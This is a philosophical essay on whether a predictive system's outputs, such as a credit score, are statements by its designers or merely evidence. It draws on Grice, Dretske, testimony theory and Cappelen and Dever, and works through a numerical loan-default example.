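# Is a predictive system's output a message from its designers? How to read model outputs and their explanations

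## Signs, statements and predictions: the terms of the question

A predictive system is a program that computes its outputs with a model fitted to data. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, judges to assess the risk that an offender will reoffend, and doctors to check moles. Chatbots are predictive systems too, since the language model inside a chatbot builds a sentence by predicting, piece by piece, how a text would continue. The outputs look like things somebody has said, because they are words, or numbers with words beside them, and people report them with the verb "say". It is harder to settle who said them, if anybody did. The candidates are the designers, meaning the people and organisation that choose a system's data, training target and settings; the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system on people, which may or may not have designed it; and the system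 itself.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) approaches the problem through a story. Lucie applies for a mortgage on her bank's website. She enters her financial history and the passwords to her social media accounts, and within a few minutes she is refused because her credit score is 550, which counts as very poor. No human was directly involved in the decision. A neural network called SmartCredit computed the score, and another part of the software used it to reject her application.

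Lucie asks what the number 550 means, and the bank says it represents how creditworthy she is. She then asks what makes it mean that, and the bank shows her a diagram of the network, which doesn't help. Finally, she asks whether the number is due to her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each of these appears in the list of about 100,000 integers that makes up her file, but it can't tell her how the network used them to calculate the number.

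### Two senses of "mean"

Lucie's first question is more complicated than the bank's answer suggests, because "mean" has at least two senses. Grice (1957) distinguished them in *Meaning* using ordinary sentences. The word has what he called its natural sense in "Those spots mean measles" and "the recent budget means that we shall have a hard year", and a non-natural sense in "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full".

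Several tests distinguish the two. Nobody can sensibly add "but he hasn't got measles" to the remark about the spots, whereas the rings still mean that the bus is full when the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats left. The conductor meant something by the rings, or should have, but nobody meant anything by the spots. It makes sense to ask what was meant by the rings and to answer in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), but what the spots mean can't be put in quotation marks. The remark about the spots, however, can easily be restated as "the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles".

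That last test has a complication that matters for machines, which is that one event can have both kinds of meaning. If the conductor is careful, the fact that the bell has rung three times may also indicate that the bus is full. Grice argues that this would be a second truth about the bell, not a restatement of what the rings mean, so establishing one kind of meaning does not establish the other. A natural sign, such as measles spots or the smoke from a fire, indicates a fact because the two are connected, without anyone meaning anything by it.

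Grice first proposed that a person means something non-naturally if they intend to make somebody believe something. He then found a counterexample. Someone who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder may intend the detective to believe that B did it, but has not told the detective anything. Grice therefore added that the person must also intend the audience to recognize this intention, which the schemer wants to keep hidden.

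Wanting someone to believe something, and wanting them to recognize that intention, is still not enough for meaning it. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a platter, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants her to believe it. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is. Grice was unwilling to call either a case of meaning something, because openly letting someone know a thing is different from telling them.

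The missing piece is that recognising the intention to inform helps persuade the audience. Someone shows Mr. X a photograph of another man being unduly familiar with Mrs. X. Mr. X would believe what it shows even if he had come across it by accident, so it hardly matters whether he notices that anyone wants to inform him. But a drawing of the same scene gives him no reason to believe anything about his wife unless he thinks the person who drew it intends to inform him and is not just doodling.

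On Grice's account, therefore, a speaker who means something intends three things: that the audience come to believe something, that they recognise this intention, and that their recognition help bring about the belief. The account also covers actions, so a policeman who waves a car down means something by it, while one who stops it by standing in its way does not. Recognising the intention must also give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. If a man's constitution made him blush whenever he recognised a certain grunt as a request to blush, the grunt would still not mean anything. From here on, "communicative intent" refers to a speaker's intention that an audience come to believe or do something partly by recognising that intention.

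The only automatic device in Grice's paper is a traffic light. He felt inclined to say that its change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the Corporation (the town council), meant this by the change. He settled for "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". Those intentions are easy to identify for a traffic light, because it has only a few possible outputs and people decided in advance what drivers should do at each of them. They are harder to identify for Lucie's credit score of 550, because nobody decided that she should get that number, although someone did decide what scores are for.

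### Assertion and testimony

A person can mean something without asserting anything, as a policeman does when he waves down a car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* shows how to turn Grice's three conditions for meaning something into a definition of assertion. On this definition, a speaker asserts a claim by intending a hearer to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe the claim at least partly for that reason. Strawson pointed out that a speaker might satisfy all three conditions while secretly wanting the hearer to think otherwise, and a fourth condition forbidding this would still allow a similar deception with a further hidden intention. Searle objected that speakers need only intend their hearers to understand them, not to be convinced. Stonewalling seems to support Searle, since a person who repeats a denial for the tenth time, with no hope of convincing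 anyone, is still asserting it.

A rival family of views explains assertion in terms of responsibility. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) defines asserting a proposition as committing oneself to its truth by explicitly presenting it as true. Both the commitment and the explicit presentation are necessary. Someone who remarks that Martha regrets drinking John's home brew takes for granted that she drank it, and will look foolish if she didn't, but has not asserted that she did. An obsolete label on a bottle still presents the contents as being such-and-such, but nobody is making that claim (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For there to be an assertion, someone must also be answerable for the claim, which means roughly that others may demand a reason for it and complain if none is given.

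The choice between these views changes what to look for behind a score. If assertion requires an intention to convince a particular hearer, designers who never heard of Lucie will have trouble asserting anything to her. If it requires commitment, their ignorance of her matters less, and the thing to find is someone who put the claim forward and has to stand behind it. (Whether a machine could take on a commitment of its own is in dispute.)

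Testimony is an assertion offered to others as a reason to believe what it says, on the speaker's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* records several competing definitions. Some philosophers equate testimony with assertion. Coady also requires that the speaker have the competence or authority to state the claim truly, and that the statement be addressed to people who need evidence on an open question. Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony. In the hearer's sense, testimony exists whenever a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey some information, whatever the speaker intended. This sense would include many machine outputs that the narrower definitions exclude, but it still requires an act of communication, and therefore someone who performs it.

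The distinction matters even if a score is accurate either way, and *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) gives a clear reason. A woman sees that a man needs the time and tells him it is noon. If he doesn't believe her because he saw her bang her watch against a lamp-post, she has no reason to feel slighted, since he doubts only the watch. If he sees nothing wrong with the watch or anything else she relied on, but still declines to take her word, he is rejecting her. An eavesdropper who dismisses the same remark slights nobody, because she was not addressing him.

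Hinchman concludes that there are two ways to give people a reason to believe something. One is to affect the evidence available to them. The other is to invite their trust. This invitation gives them a reason directly, through their understanding of what the speaker is doing, and makes the speaker accountable to them if the claim turns out to be unfounded. *Getting Told and Being Believed* defends a similar view, that an utterance is a reason to believe because the speaker openly assumes responsibility for its truth. Defenders of such views often contrast assurances, which can only be given deliberately, with fingerprints. A fingerprint at the ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not they wanted to leave it.

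Lackey's objection to this view also uses an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She knows your friend as well as you do and is just as good a judge of what people tell her. Only you received an assurance, but it's hard to see how your belief is any better supported than hers. Another objection is that small children learn from their parents well before they can understand intentions about intentions. These objections seriously weaken the idea that assurance is a special source of justification, but they don't affect the point about accountability. If the shop turns out to be shut, you can complain to your friend that she misled you, but Evelyn can't. Lucie, who has lost a house, has an obvious interest in knowing whether she is in your position or Evelyn's, or is merely reading a fingerprint.

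In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) uses a thermometer to illustrate how people check instruments. They check whether it is calibrated, not whether it is honest. Petruzella observes that people instead treat chatbots like a person giving testimony. They argue with chatbots, accept their corrections as corrections and get annoyed when the chatbots are evasive. The evidence is informal, as Petruzella acknowledges (introspection, the design of the products and how people cite them), but few users will find the observation surprising. This is evidence about the users, who might behave this way whether or not anyone was testifying through the system.

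### How a predictive system comes to give an output

Cappelen and Dever describe SmartCredit's construction in enough detail to show where human decisions enter. The network started as a general-purpose one with no connection to credit. It has ten layers of 128 small units each, joined by about 150,000 connections with adjustable weights. Numbers go in at the top, each layer transforms them and passes them down, and a number between 1 and 1000 comes out at the bottom, which is useless until the network has been trained.

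The programmers then collected millions of old credit cases, each containing a person's history and the score a human credit assessor had given them. The training program ran a case through the network and measured the error, which was how far the network's result was from the assessor's score. It calculated which small changes to the weights would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated the process many times. This process is called fitting a model. Given different training cases, the same network could have ended up sorting people by political affiliation or favourite films.

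The people involved made five kinds of choice. They chose the data, and so whose past the model would draw on. They chose the target, the quantity the outputs had to match, which for SmartCredit was the assessors' old scores and not whether anyone repaid a loan. They chose the error measure, which determines what counts as a near miss. Somebody, often the deployer, chose the threshold at which a number leads to a refusal. And somebody chose the wording of the label. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this last choice with Alfred, an imaginary AI developer, who talks about SkinVision, a program for assessing moles. It prints a line such as "Malignancy chance = 73%" for convenience, but its designers could have had it output the graph of a function and trained doctors to read that.

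Nobody chose Lucie's score of 550. The designers chose a procedure that determined the model's weights, and those weights and her file together determined the score. To find out her score, the designers would have had to run the program, as the bank did.

### Lucie's loan in numbers

SmartCredit is too large for anyone to follow, so a much smaller, invented model may help Lucie. It uses two facts about an applicant, late payments and low income, to predict the risk of default, meaning failure to repay. The bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is 30% or more.

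| Applicant | Predicted risk of default | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither late payments nor low income | 10% | Approve |
| Low income only | 15% | Approve |
| Late payments only | 25% | Approve |
| Both | 40% | Refuse |

Lucie has both a low income and late payments, so her figure is 40% and the bank refuses her the loan. With only one of these problems, she would have got it. Starting from 10%, low income alone adds 5 points and late payments alone add 15, which would bring her to 30%. The other 10 points are added only when the two occur together.

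Fitting could produce such a figure. Suppose that 40% of the past borrowers with both problems defaulted, and let p be the model's output for this group, where 1 stands for a default and 0 for a repayment. If the designers measure error by squaring the gap between output and outcome, the average error is 0.4(1 − p)² + 0.6p². Fitting minimizes this error, so the output is p = 0.4, the default rate in the records.

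Now suppose they measure error by the size of the gap, without squaring it. The average becomes 0.4(1 − p) + 0.6p, or 0.4 + 0.2p, which is smallest at p = 0. Fitted to the same records with the same target, the model would give Lucie a risk of 0%. If the other groups' default rates also match the table, it would give everyone else 0% too, and the bank would lend to them all. With the original model and a threshold of 45%, Lucie's figure would still be 40%, but she would get her mortgage. Her refusal depends on decisions like these, none of which was about her in particular.

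So "40%" can be read in either of Grice's ways. If it is a natural sign, like the spots, the fact that the model gave 40% indicates something, perhaps about Lucie and perhaps only about the records. If it is a statement, like the rings on the bell, there should be somebody who meant by it that Lucie has a 40% chance of defaulting, or who at least has to answer for that claim.

Asking for an explanation may not clear this up, because Lucie could get any of three things called an explanation. A feature attribution is a calculation performed on the model that divides its output into amounts credited to each input, such as so many points for late payments and so many for low income. A self-explanation is a further output in which the system gives its own account, in words, of why it gave an earlier one, such as a chatbot's reply when a user asks for its reasons. A notice of reasons is a statement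 from the deployer to a person about why an automated decision went as it did, which in Lucie's case would be a letter from the bank. These three explanations may not agree.

Two questions remain about Lucie's 40%. The first is who, if anyone, says it. The second is whether any explanation she receives of it is evidence of how the model works, what its builders intended, or something else.

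## Treating a prediction as evidence, and finding out what it is evidence of

The bank can act on Lucie's 40% without knowing who, if anyone, is saying it. A doctor can diagnose measles from a patient's spots even though nobody put them there as a message. If the number is evidence in the same way, the bank needs to know only what it indicates and how strongly, which it can work out from its own records.

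### Information that nobody put there to be read

Banks record late payments so that they can collect the money, and the people who make those entries aren't trying to predict which borrowers will default years later. The entries still hold information about default, because people who pay late and earn little default more often than others. Fitting a model is a way to extract that information.

Fred Dretske defined this kind of information exactly in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal r, such as the reading on a gauge, carries the information that a claim is true if the claim's probability is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone, where k is whatever the person looking at the signal already knows. The definition does not require a speaker or an intention. If only a ninety-year-old tree can have ninety rings, then even before anyone thought of counting them,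 the rings carried the information that the tree was ninety years old.

Dretske used a shell game to show why k matters. A peanut is under one of four shells. One player has already looked under two of them and found nothing when a second player arrives. Together they turn over a third shell, which is also empty. The first player now has the information that the peanut is under the fourth shell, while the second player, who saw the same empty shell, has only ruled out one of the four.

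Requiring a probability of 1 sounds strict, but it ensures that information carries through a chain. If one gauge shows what a second gauge reads, and the second shows the pressure in a boiler, then the first ought to show the pressure too. With a lower standard, it might not. Two links that each hold 95% of the time may give a chain that holds only about 90% of the time, and a long enough chain would carry no information about the boiler.

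By Dretske's standard, Lucie's 40% carries information about her and about past borrowers. Only people with both a low income and late payments get 40% from the four-group model, so anyone who knows the table can tell from the number that Lucie has both. Anyone who also knows how the designers fitted the model can tell that 40% of past borrowers like her defaulted. But the bank wants to know what Lucie will do, and the number is only evidence about that. It changes how likely she is to default, but it does not carry the information that she will default or that she will repay.

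### A thousand borrowers

Suppose the records cover 1,000 past applicants, and that the bank lent to all of them because it didn't yet have the model.

| Group | Applicants | Defaulted | Repaid | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither late payments nor low income | 600 | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| Low income only | 200 | 30 | 170 | 15% |
| Late payments only | 100 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Both | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
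| Everyone | 1,000 | 155 | 845 | 15.5% |

With the model and its 30% threshold, the bank would have refused the 100 people who had both problems. That group holds 40 of the 155 defaulters (25.8%) and 60 of the 845 repayers (7.1%). Dividing one share by the other gives a likelihood ratio, the usual measure of how strongly a piece of evidence favours one possibility over another:

(40/155) ÷ (60/845) ≈ 3.6

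So a defaulter was about 3.6 times as likely as a repayer to be in the refused group. Before anyone looks at a score, the odds that an applicant will default are 155 to 845. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 3.6 gives odds of 40 to 60 for someone the model would refuse.

A refusal is therefore evidence of default, even though 60 of the 100 people refused would have repaid. Default was unlikely to begin with, and evidence of this strength makes it much more likely but still less likely than not. Most of the defaulters, 115 of the 155, are among the 900 people the bank would have accepted. The other scores are weaker evidence. A score of 15% is almost no evidence (its likelihood ratio is 0.96) because it barely differs from the overall default rate.

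Statisticians call scores like these calibrated, meaning that the proportion of people who default at each score matches the score. Of the people scored at 40%, for example, 40% default. The four-group model is calibrated on these records because fitting set each group's output equal to its default rate. But calibration alone doesn't make scores useful for choosing between people, since a model that gave all 1,000 people a score of 15.5% would also be calibrated.

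Two calibrated models can also disagree about the same person. Suppose the bank had recorded who had been in the same job for five years. Of the 100 people with both problems, 50 had been, and 10 of them defaulted. Of the other 50, 30 defaulted. A model that also used job history would score the first group at 20% and the second at 60%, and it would be calibrated too. If Lucie has been in her job for five years, the original model scores her at 40% and the new one at 20%, and she gets her mortgage if the bank uses the new one.

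Neither number is a mistake. Each is how often the members of some group defaulted in the past, and the designers chose the group when they chose the inputs. The model doesn't measure a risk that belongs to Lucie apart from any group, and whether such a risk exists is a hard question in the philosophy of probability. Adding inputs doesn't change this. SmartCredit uses so many numbers per person that probably nobody in its training data matches Lucie exactly, so her score depends on the past loans of other people whom the fitted weights treat as similar to her.

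It matters that the data come from the past because default rates change. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) is about language models, but its laboratory example also fits the bank well. Two sources produce the same sentence, that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. One is a calibrated assay, with logs, reference standards and later checks that would expose an error. The other is a language model that has only text to go on and produces the figure because similar figures are common in that kind of document. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the assay includes a process for correcting it against the lead in the sample.

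The bank's model starts out more like the assay, since real defaults corrected it during fitting. Once the bank begins to use it, the people at 40% get no loans, so they neither default nor repay. If the economy improves and the rate for people like Lucie falls to 20%, the bank's later records won't show it, though they would show a similar change among accepted applicants within a few years. The bank could find out by lending to a random few of the people it would normally refuse, but otherwise it gets no new evidence about Lucie's group.

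### Whether evidence is all there is

All of this treats the 40% as a natural sign. Cappelen and Dever discuss the view that the outputs of such systems are only ever natural signs, which they call No-Content-Just-Evidence. Content is what a sentence or a thought represents as being so. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has content, so it can be true or false. Their example is StopSignDetector, a neural network that designers train on photographs already sorted by whether they show a stop sign. When it detects a stop sign, a red light blinks. On the evidence-only view, people should believe there is a stop sign when the light blinks, because the detector is reliable, but the blink is no more about stop signs than smoke is about fire.

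The view's great attraction is that we don't need to find a speaker. Cappelen and Dever's developer Alfred says the bank should take Lucie's score into account because a very reliable program produced it, not because the number means anything. He also imagines a program that beeps when a pedestrian is in the road, at first to warn a human driver and later as part of a self-driving car. Alfred only wants the car to miss the pedestrian, and he doesn't care whether the beep ever meant "pedestrian". The philosopher who argues with him replies that a hammer may need no content, but people use credit scores to learn things, and to do that they must know what the scores mean. I don't think Alfred has to accept this, since people also learn things from tree rings, and they only need to know what the rings correlate with.

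Cappelen and Dever have two more serious objections. One is that nobody is entitled to call the program a reliable stop-sign detector. The network responds to some mathematical property of the pixels, which they label S and which is probably too complicated for anyone to grasp. Training shows only that most photographs in the stop-sign pile have S and most in the other pile lack it, and a great many properties would fit those two piles. Two networks trained on the same photographs, with some randomness in the process, may sort new photographs slightly differently, in which case they must be detecting different properties. It is then unclear why the property that either network detects should go along with stop signs in future.

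Designers can test the network by holding back some of the photographs during training and trying it on them afterwards. If it gets 99% of them right, they have good statistical reason to expect S and stop signs to occur together in further photographs from the same source, whatever S is.

Such a test is weak evidence of how the system will perform under other conditions, and there the second objection has more force. A network with an excellent record may fail when a sign has a few bits of coloured tape on it, or when an image has been altered in ways people can't see. Cappelen and Dever take this to show that S and stop signs merely coincided in the training cases, with no causal connection between them. That seems too strong, since stop signs do cause the patterns in photographs of them. But other things can produce or destroy the same patterns. People can fake most natural signs, as a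 child does by holding a thermometer against a lamp, and a sign is weaker evidence when somebody has a motive to fake it. Banks face this problem when applicants find out what raises a score.

It's also not obvious that content would help. Suppose the blink does mean that there is a stop sign. If someone fools the detector, it then produces a falsehood instead of misleading evidence, and the driver is in as much danger as before. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that their objections are conclusive. They guess that a theory of evidence good enough to answer the objections would be very close to a theory of content, and that the two approaches would merge.

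Evidence alone doesn't supply a standard of error, because a natural sign usually indicates several things at once. Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni (2024), in *Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?*, mention mutations of the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. In a healthy person, these indicate a raised risk of breast cancer. In a patient, they can indicate how likely the cancer is to return, and they also help doctors identify who is suitable for a particular class of drugs. Nothing about the mutation singles out one of these as what it is about, and a mutation isn't an error if the cancer never develops. Lucie's 40% likewise indicates her income, her payment record and a default rate. Whether it would be wrong if she repaid depends on which of these it has to represent correctly.

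### Meaning from training and use

In their own account, Cappelen and Dever look for that standard outside the program. They compare searching a network's weights for meaning to examining a banknote's threads to find out why it is valuable. The note's value comes from how people use it, so examining the paper won't reveal it. Philosophers call a theory of meaning externalist if it holds that what words or thoughts are about depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as history and surroundings.

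Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby Richard Feynman, their friends pick up the name, and others learn it from them. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him, because the chain began with his naming and each speaker intended to use the name as the previous one had. SmartCredit has no intentions and took no part in a naming, but Cappelen and Dever propose that training can fix what its output is about instead. On their account, fitting the network to past cases that programmers have labelled as high or low risk ties its output to the property of being high risk, so the output is about that property even when it is wrong about a particular person.

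The proposal leaves a lot open, as they point out. Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels thousands of old loans but marks three people as high risk by mistake. The output might then be about being high risk, or about being either high risk or one of those three. Suppose Pat also makes up some borrowers to get more data. There's no fact about whether an imaginary person would have repaid, so perhaps the output is about being someone Pat would consider high risk. On one version of the theory, the output is about the property the labelled cases actually share. On another, it is about the property Pat intended the labels to mark. SmartCredit has the same problem on a large scale, because it was trained to predict the assessors' old scores. Its score of 550 for Lucie could be about her creditworthiness or about what an assessor would have thought of her.

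Even the choice of error measure can affect a model's outputs. The squared measure from the loan example is called the Brier score. A common alternative uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose a model gives someone a 1% chance of defaulting and they default. A forecast of 0.1% would have raised the Brier penalty by less than 2%, but the logarithmic penalty by 50%. Training with the logarithmic measure therefore steers a network away from extreme errors. Both measures would give Lucie 40% in the four-group model, because it can match every group's rate exactly. They can lead to different outputs when a network can reduce some errors only by increasing others.

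Cappelen and Dever imagine that bitcoin speculators are especially hard for SmartCredit to assess. Depending on how content is tied to the error measure, its output could mean "high risk" or "either a bitcoin speculator or high risk". They recommend choosing the reading that would give the people interpreting the output the most knowledge. Which reading does this depends on how many speculators apply for loans and what the bank intends to do with the answer, so the same output could mean different things at two banks. They accept that what a system's output is about can vary with the interpreter's aims. This is awkward for Lucie, who is also interpreting the output but has different aims from the bank's.

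### From default to costly default

Cappelen and Dever's story about another bank is a good test of their account. A programmer trains a system on thousands of old loans to detect which applicants will default. It works well, but some mistakes cost the bank far more than others. The programmer therefore changes the training feedback to penalize each mistake by the amount of money it would have cost. The system is now wrong about default more often than before, but profits go up.

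In the loan example, suppose the bank earns £3,000 on every loan that is repaid and loses £10,000 on every default, except that a public guarantee limits its loss to £4,000 when the borrower has a low income. The bank then loses an average of £250 when it lends to someone with late payments only (0.75 × £3,000 − 0.25 × £10,000 = −£250), but gains an average of £200 when it lends to someone like Lucie (0.6 × £3,000 − 0.4 × £4,000 = £200).

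| Group | Default rate | Average gain per loan | Decision when trained on default | Decision when trained on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | £1,700 | Approve | Approve |
| Low income only | 15% | £1,950 | Approve | Approve |
| Late payments only | 25% | −£250 | Approve | Refuse |
| Both | 40% | £200 | Refuse | Approve |

Lucie now gets her mortgage, and the 100 people with only late payments are refused. The system has become worse at detecting default. It used to make 175 mistakes, refusing 60 people who would have repaid and accepting 115 who would default. Now it makes 205, refusing 75 and accepting 130. But the bank's total gain on the 1,000 loans rises from £1,385,000 to £1,430,000.

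Cappelen and Dever suggest that the extra 30 mistakes aren't mistakes, because the new training has turned a detector of default into a detector of costly default. An approval that used to mean "safe from default" now means "safe from costly default". Nobody decided on this new meaning, although somebody did decide to change the feedback. The programmer may not have noticed that the meaning changed, and the screen may still read "high risk of default". A strength of their account is that it explains how the meaning could change without anyone intending it to, and why anybody who still went by the old label would misjudge how well the system was working.

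Someone who thinks an output is only evidence can describe the same events without mentioning meaning. A refusal's likelihood ratio in favour of default has fallen from 3.6 to about 1.8, so a refusal is now worse evidence of default, but it is better evidence that a loan would lose money. The bank's purposes can provide the standard of error, just as a user's purposes would for a hammer that kept bending nails. So the example shows that training and use determine what counts as a mistake, which both sides can accept, but it doesn't show that the output itself has content. Either way, anyone interpreting a refusal has to find out what feedback the system was trained on, and they can't learn that from the label.

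The next part of the story is harder for the externalist account. The programmer, who is no expert in finance, stops specifying which loans are bad and uses the bank's overall financial health as the feedback. Profits rise again, and the chief executive asks what the program looks for in an application. Cappelen and Dever find it unsatisfying to answer that it looks for loans that will improve the bank's financial health. If a human adviser gave that answer about a successful method, they argue, everyone would suspect the adviser of holding something back. The answer gives the reason for looking for certain features but doesn't identify them. If a program can also revise its own scoring rule, the people who built it may not even know what the feedback is.

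A similar problem arises with a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training. When its results start to differ from the original labels, it may have become better at detecting cancer than the doctors who labelled the cases, found a medically more useful category that only partly overlaps with what doctors call cancer, or started responding to some irrelevant feature of the blood. Cappelen and Dever say that no simple application of Kripke's theory will decide whether its outputs are still about cancer. But doctors could find out which of the three had happened by following the patients.

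### Oracles and algorithms

The sociologist Elena Esposito argues that algorithmic prediction resembles ancient divination more than it resembles ordinary statistics. She explains in the interview *Systems Theory and Algorithmic Futures* (Esposito, Sold and Zimmermann) that both rely on patterns and correlations and predict without explaining. Both are also supposed to reveal an order that people can't see for themselves, in the cosmos for divination and in a mass of data for algorithms.

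Esposito and colleagues describe three similarities between divination and algorithmic prediction. Divination was performative, meaning that a prediction could help bring about or prevent what it foretold, as when Oedipus fulfilled the oracle by trying to escape it. Similarly, an online shop's recommendation can lead a customer to buy a product they hadn't thought of. Divination also answered questions about individuals, such as whether someone's child would have a big nose, and a predictive system likewise gives a result for a particular person. Finally, both are opaque, since no one could expect to follow the gods' reasoning, and even programmers often can't follow how a neural network reaches its result.

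According to Esposito and colleagues, algorithms give precise indications for a specific case instead of probable trends in a population. This is true of how banks use a score, since Lucie receives the 40% and doesn't get the loan. But the score itself comes from the record of 100 other people, so it does describe a trend in a population. Anyone who takes the 40% as a glimpse of Lucie's own future is treating it as an oracle, which the model gives them no reason to do.

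The comparison with Oedipus works better. If the bank lent to Lucie at a higher interest rate because of her score, the larger payments could push her into default, and the prediction would have helped cause the default. When the bank refuses her, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction, whereas a shop finds out when a customer ignores its recommendation.

Esposito distinguishes the two practices, and Kahn (2018) reports the main difference in *Omens and algorithms*, a response to one of Esposito's lectures. Diviners believed that the gods could see a future that already existed and was unavoidable. An algorithm works only from present data and can't take into account what will happen once people act on its predictions. Esposito and colleagues add that people in modern societies think of the future as open. On this view, not even a god could know the future in advance, because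 it doesn't exist until people's decisions produce it. An ancient client whose oracle seemed to fail could therefore suppose that someone had misread the signs of a settled future, but a bank can't explain a failed prediction that way.

Their 2024 article nevertheless puts algorithms closer to the oracle than Kahn's report of the lecture does. It contrasts them with probability theory, which measures how much people know now. A probability of 37% describes that knowledge, and the event itself will either happen or not. The article argues that algorithms claim to reveal the structures of the future directly. Some of the people who sell them may claim this, but Lucie's 40% is an ordinary probability. *Unpredictability* (Esposito, 2020) is more cautious and holds that the future remains unpredictable even when algorithmic predictions are correct.

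Kahn agrees that relying on such predictions is a concern, but mainly because of the data. An accurate prediction shows only that the algorithm fits its own data, and data are never neutral. Kahn cites a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that risk scores for offenders wrongly flagged people of colour as likely future criminals at almost twice the rate for white people. The loan records show that calibration does not prevent such disparities. The original model would have refused 60 (26%) of the 230 people with low incomes who repaid, but none of the 615 other people who repaid.

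Sun-ha Hong's *Predictions without Futures* (2022) is more sceptical about what prediction is for. As Esposito and colleagues describe it, Hong thinks algorithmic prediction gets people used to believing the future is predictable, even though events keep proving otherwise. They agree with Hong that the value of these systems doesn't lie mainly in correct forecasts, but they think it lies in helping people make decisions now. The bank's model could do that even while being wrong about most of the people it refuses.

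*Algorithmic Divination* (Lazaro, 2023) compares arguments for big data with Cicero's dialogue on divination from 44 BC. In the dialogue, Cicero's brother Quintus defends diviners by saying that people should look at results, not causes. He sees no use in asking whether Jupiter told the crow to croak on the left, because observers have long recorded what followed such signs. He adds that people trust medicinal plants without knowing how they work. Lazaro finds almost the same argument among big data enthusiasts, who say that a prediction only has to work and doesn't need to be explained.

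Quintus is right that a sign can be good evidence even if nobody knows why. But he relies on examples of successful predictions, which aren't enough to show what a sign is worth. We also have to count how often the sign appears and the event doesn't follow. A bank that defended its model in Quintus's way would point to the 40 people it refused who would have defaulted and leave out the 60 who would have repaid.

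## Testing whether the designers said it

If Lucie's 40% is a statement and not just a sign, the designers are the obvious candidates for having made it. They built the model, and somebody wrote the words that appear beside the number. Alfred, the sceptical developer in Cappelen and Dever's dialogue, comes to this view after first holding that only the person who reads an output says anything. On his first view, a doctor who remarks that SkinVision says a mole is probably malignant is telling the patient so himself and phrasing it loosely. The philosopher replies that it is quite a coincidence that the words on the printout match what the doctor means so well. Alfred answers that the designers supplied those words to help doctors. He then realises that if the words inform the doctor, and the programmer put them there to do so, the programmer is speaking and the doctor only passes on what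 she said.

### The case for the designers

Alfred compares SkinVision to a program that prints "Hello World", the traditional first exercise for people learning to code. The programmer uses that program to greet the world, and the program itself isn't greeting anyone. Alfred sees SkinVision as a more complicated device of the same sort. When it prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", he thinks the programmer is indirectly announcing this to the doctor.

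The comparison is stronger than it looks, because a programmer can attach conditions to a message and still be its author. Suppose a bank's programmer writes an instruction to print "Your card has expired" when a card's date has passed. She will never hear of most customers who see the message, but it's natural to say that she, or her bank, tells each of them that their card has expired. This satisfies Grice's conditions, because she decided what people in that situation should believe, chose words to make them believe it, and expected them to realise that the bank was informing them. She could add a hundred more conditions without obviously ceasing to be the speaker, so Alfred can fairly ask why 150,000 weights should make a difference.

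Cases of deception seem to support him too. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a car navigation system to make it misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass the retailer's shops. Nickel calls the directions insincere because the engineers know the system is supposed to give the fastest route and deliberately make it give a different one. If people can lie through a system's output, they can presumably make honest statements through it too.

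But people can deceive without telling anyone anything, as when Grice's schemer leaves B's handkerchief near a murder scene. The coffee case looks like a lie because somebody has offered the system to drivers as a way to find the fastest route. Without that offer, the directions would only be misleading evidence. So the example supports Alfred only where designers have let users know how to interpret the outputs.

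### The perverse programmer

The philosopher in the dialogue replies with a story about a programmer in a perverse mood. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that SkinVision's outputs mean whatever its programmer wants them to mean.
2. The programmer leaves the trained network alone but changes the text it prints. The result that used to appear as "Malignancy chance = 73%" now appears as "Subject is guilty of second degree murder".
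3. SkinVision would then be announcing verdicts, which would make it a piece of legal software.
4. But it isn't legal software. Its training made it a detector of malignant moles, and new text on a screen doesn't change that.

Alfred protests that it would be very bad legal software. The philosopher agrees, but thinks it's absurd that it would be legal software at all. The philosopher also admits that this version is weaker because the new text is an English sentence that already has a meaning, which may be why it's tempting to think somebody is accusing the patient. If a monkey banging on a keyboard happened to type "To be or not to be, that is the question", the sentence would mean something even though the monkey had said nothing.

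The philosopher therefore tries a version without words. The programmer of StopSignDetector decides that its blinking red light should announce a giraffe, but doesn't change the code. If the light means what she wants it to mean, the system now detects giraffes very badly. Alfred accepts that programmers' plans are a poor guide to what an output means when those plans are secret and strange. He falls back on the example of the pocket calculator, which is useful for finding 58 + 67 whatever anyone intends the display to mean.

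Alfred conceded more than he needed to. On Grice's account, a speaker must intend her audience to recognise what she intends. The programmer kept her giraffe plan private, so she can't expect drivers to work it out, and she hasn't told them that there is a giraffe ahead. If she had written "red light = giraffe" in the owner's manual, drivers could reasonably complain that she was telling them something false whenever the light came on with no giraffe ahead.

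The murder label is public, and it looks like a clear case of a designer saying something. A programmer who attached it to a mole scanner would be viciously accusing patients, and they would know whom to blame. Her claim would have nothing to do with what the network detects, but it would still be a claim, just as someone who looks at a thermometer and announces the time is making a claim about the time.

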